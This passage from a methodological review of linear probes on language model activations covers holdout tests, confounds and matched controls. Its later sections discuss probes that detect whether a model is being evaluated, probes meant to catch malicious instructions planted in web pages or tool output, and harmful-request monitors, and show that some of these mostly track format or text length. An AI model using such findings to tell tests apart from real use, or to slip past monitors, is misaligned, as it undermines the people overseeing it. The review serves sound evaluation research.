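with one term per country. This gives every French place a latitude of 46 and every Japanese place a latitude of 36. The predictions would look like a map, but the map would exist only in the probe's weights, which come from the labels. If France were missing from the training data, u_France would get no weight, and the probe would put French places near the average latitude of the other countries.

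Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time, trained a probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing group. They measured performance by proximity error. For each test item, this is the share of items whose predicted positions are closer to that item's true position than its own prediction is. Zero is perfect, and random predictions give 0.5. A miss of 500 km therefore produces a larger error on the East Coast of the United States, where places are close together, than in Siberia. The table gives average errors for Llama-2-70B.

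| Data | Category left out | Error with ordinary split | Error with category left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

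The world probe kept about 78% of its advantage over chance when its training data included no places from the country being tested, so most of what it used applies across borders. The rest depended on training with that country's coordinates. The New York probe lost most of its advantage. Performance on dates hardly fell when a century was left out, but this is an easier test because the neighboring centuries stay in the training data. A probe could date seventeenth-century figures from their resemblance to people of the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries.

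The probe mapped the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. Overlapping categories could also produce this pattern, though a separate, unrelated direction for each country could not. If the model also represents whether a place is Mediterranean or Spanish-speaking, a probe can use those features to place a country left out of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features would fit their results.

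They also left whole types of entity out of the probe's training data, in case the model represents the latitude of a city and the latitude of a lake in different directions. The error for Llama-2-70B rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world data and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. It rose most for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ordered these works well, so it had probably shifted all the dates of the missing type earlier or all of them later.

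### A baseline from word statistics

Texts about places in the same region share words for languages, food and weather, and texts about people of the same era share the vocabulary of their time. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much probes can learn from these associations by repeating the probes for world places and historical figures on static word vectors. A word's static vector summarises which other words tend to appear near it, and is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors.

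An average of word vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. These vectors are also static, but each belongs to one particular place or person. The table compares them with two language models on the same names. Cells with two numbers give the results for latitude and longitude.

| Input to the probe | R², places | Correlation within countries | Median error, places | R², year of death |
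|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

R² is high partly because most of the variation in coordinates lies between countries. A lookup table that gave each place the average coordinates of its country would have an R² of about 0.96, higher than that of any Llama-2 probe. Within countries, even Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions. Within centuries, none of the inputs produced a meaningful ordering of people's deaths.

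These results show that word co-occurrence in ordinary text is enough to place most names roughly. A high R² on new names is therefore no evidence that the model contains a map. But the article vectors had an advantage, because someone had already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out from the name which place or person it refers to.

It is still unclear whether the model has anything like a map. Barenholtz subtracted from each Llama-2-7B activation everything that a linear function of the country could predict, and trained new probes on the remainder. The new probes had an R² of at most 0.01, because only 3% to 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries. Within countries, however, their predictions still correlated with true latitude (0.55) and true longitude (0.53). These correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed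 what the static word vectors could predict within countries. The activations therefore contain some geography finer than countries, though it could consist of associations with regions that the static word vectors miss.

Barenholtz did not test Llama-2-70B. Decoding cannot show what a model does with the information, but Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence on that point. They fixed the output of one date-related neuron in Llama-2-7B at a range of values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

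Static vectors also did well on internal states. Barenholtz used stories that convey one of 12 emotions without naming it, and tested on topics absent from training. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Holding out topics did not bring accuracy down to chance, presumably because stories about the same emotion, such as grief, share vocabulary across topics.

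### Dependence and confounding

A grouped split deals with dependence between rows, such as two tokens from one response, by testing the probe on new groups. It does not remove confounding, where something other than the property of interest varies with the label across the whole dataset. For example, if a prompt format is used only for positive cases, the new groups will have the same confound.

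More data doesn't remove a confound either. In the toy model with a real signal, correct and incorrect responses differ by 2a along one direction, and the formulas hold whatever that direction represents. If correct responses always came with a different prompt format, the format could produce the same difference. In that case, as the number of responses grows, leakage still shrinks and accuracy on new responses still approaches Φ(a), but only because the probe gets better at detecting the format.

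In the extreme case, the confound and the label are the same variable. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently: deduction, generalisation from examples, and choosing the best explanation. Each type came from its own benchmark. A linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy, and a permutation test gave p < 0.0002. When they removed everything in the activations that benchmark, number of answer options and response length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to chance.

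Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format. Their warning about such datasets is sound, but this analysis can't establish that conclusion. Each benchmark contains only one reasoning type, so removing the differences between benchmarks also removes any differences between reasoning types, whether or not the model represents types of reasoning. Holding out a benchmark doesn't help either, because the training set then has no examples of its label. The researcher needs at least two benchmarks for each type, so that one can be held out for testing.

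A better design crosses the label with the suspected confound, so that each label appears with each value of the confound. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rewrote user requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the evaluation prompts written as conversation.

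A new probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, and it correctly classified all of the conversational evaluation prompts. The low rate on rewritten requests is strong evidence that the original probe relied on format. The perfect result on conversational evaluation prompts is weaker evidence that the new probe detects evaluation, because those prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe could have learned to recognise.

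### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Accuracy can be perfect even when a score partly measures the wrong property. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Now compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.8 × N.

Under s₂, every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most 0.8. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes if the writer's opinion of the food changes while their opinion of the service stays the same.

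Klein measured this effect in probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, the target and a second property, the nuisance, matched in 90% of cases. Klein then tested the probes on texts edited to change only the nuisance, keeping the edits that passed checks by two other language models. Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score divided by the gap between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would. The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

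| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. Leakage does not explain the result for restaurants, because Klein kept all versions of a review on the same side of the split. The highest AUROCs among the Qwen probes, up to 0.966, fell to between 0.44 and 0.69 on reviews where opinions of food and service differed.

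The effect came mainly from the correlation in the training data. When the target and the nuisance matched in only half of the training cases, the average effect nearly disappeared in three of the four settings and shrank in the restaurant reviews. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, but probes came to rely on it when Klein selected training data in which it was correlated with negative reviews.

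A researcher who has labels for the nuisance can choose the probe that does best on cases where the target and nuisance labels differ. Klein combined this with removing the nuisance's direction from the activations. In Qwen, sensitivity to food fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.03, while AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on average. The method works only for confounds the researcher has thought of. The restaurant figures come from only 86 edits, and the checks by language models are imperfect.

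### Matched controls for a near-perfect probe

Another way to look for a confound is to change the property of interest and keep everything else the same. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues tested their probes for malicious instructions planted in web pages this way. One probe read the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, as it followed recorded web tasks. In the attacked steps, the screenshot contained a banner with a malicious instruction. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on test data that shared no trajectories with the training data.

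Only the attacked screenshots have a banner, so they differ from the clean ones in more than their malicious content. Li and colleagues therefore added three other banners to the same screenshots, in the same position and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC, this banner against clean steps | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | not applicable |
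| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected meaningless text as well as it detected an attack, and its scores did not separate the two. With only 20 test trajectories, the 95% interval for that comparison runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so a moderate difference is possible. The probe may also respond somewhat to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 90% of pairs. But the comparison used only five different harmless instructions, too few to represent ordinary web text.

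Li and colleagues also tested attacks hidden in the page's underlying text and in the output of a tool. The probes' AUROCs were 0.705 and 0.771, but a logistic regression on four numbers scored 1.000 on both. One of those numbers was the increase in prompt length over the clean version of the same step, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. This increase alone separates the two classes in this dataset, though a deployed monitor could not calculate it without a clean version for comparison. When Li and colleagues instead inserted harmless text of roughly similar length, the probes scored it higher than the malicious text in 70% and 85% of trajectories.

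A banner probe trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.492 on the real labels. This control showed no problem, but it gives about 0.5 whether the original probe detected malice or just text.

### Are category holdouts too harsh?

A useful probe can score poorly on a held-out category because the test makes it extrapolate. Ecologists have debated this problem for maps of forests and species, where nearby locations resemble each other. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommended holding out whole blocks of data wherever such dependence exists. They also warned that a block may contain conditions that occur nowhere else, so the measured error can overstate the error under familiar conditions.

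Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, rejected spatial holdouts for evaluating maps. They repeatedly sampled 500 locations from a map of forest biomass in the Amazon, trained a model on each sample, and compared the estimated error with the true error over the whole map. When the samples were spread across the region, random splits gave nearly unbiased estimates, while spatial holdouts greatly overstated the error. When the samples were clustered, random splits understated it. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found in other simulations that spatial holdouts were usually more accurate than random splits, but overstated the error when they removed too much data at once.

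The disagreement is largely about which locations the model will have to predict. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) proposes choosing folds so that test points are as far from their training points as the locations on the final map are from the sample. This is a practical version of the condition for an unbiased score. In the paper's simulations, the method worked for both scattered and clustered samples, but its scores were too optimistic for an entirely new region. A developer could do something similar for a deployed probe by measuring how far incoming prompts are from the nearest training prompt, which requires no labels.

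A claim about what a network represents differs from a forecast for a known set of future cases. If activations encode latitude the same way everywhere, a probe trained on some countries should work at least partly on others. Linnenbrink and colleagues limit their advice to prediction and say that modelling for explanation probably calls for tests that force the model to extrapolate.

Such tests still need careful interpretation. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, R² was below zero for every input, including the activations of Llama-2-7B. With the Americas missing, the median error in longitude was over 140 degrees for both language models. This is weak evidence about whether a map exists, because nearly all of the Americas lie west of almost every place in the training data. The failure on Oceania is more informative. Australia's longitudes overlap with those of Japan and Indonesia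 or lie slightly further east, yet the Llama-2-7B probe's median error for Oceania was 148 degrees.

A fairer holdout leaves out categories whose values lie within the range of the training data, such as a country surrounded by others. The researcher can also score relative position separately from absolute position, or use a few labelled places from the held-out country to adjust the probe's intercept and scale before testing it on the rest. If the probe predicts well after this adjustment, its direction works in the held-out country, even if its original predictions were far off.

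If a monitor's future requests will resemble its training data, the less strict test of splitting by conversation gives a fair estimate. The monitor can then safely rely on wording as long as wording continues to predict harm, but that link may not hold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. Decision thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another, so a developer has to measure false alarms on the monitor's own traffic.
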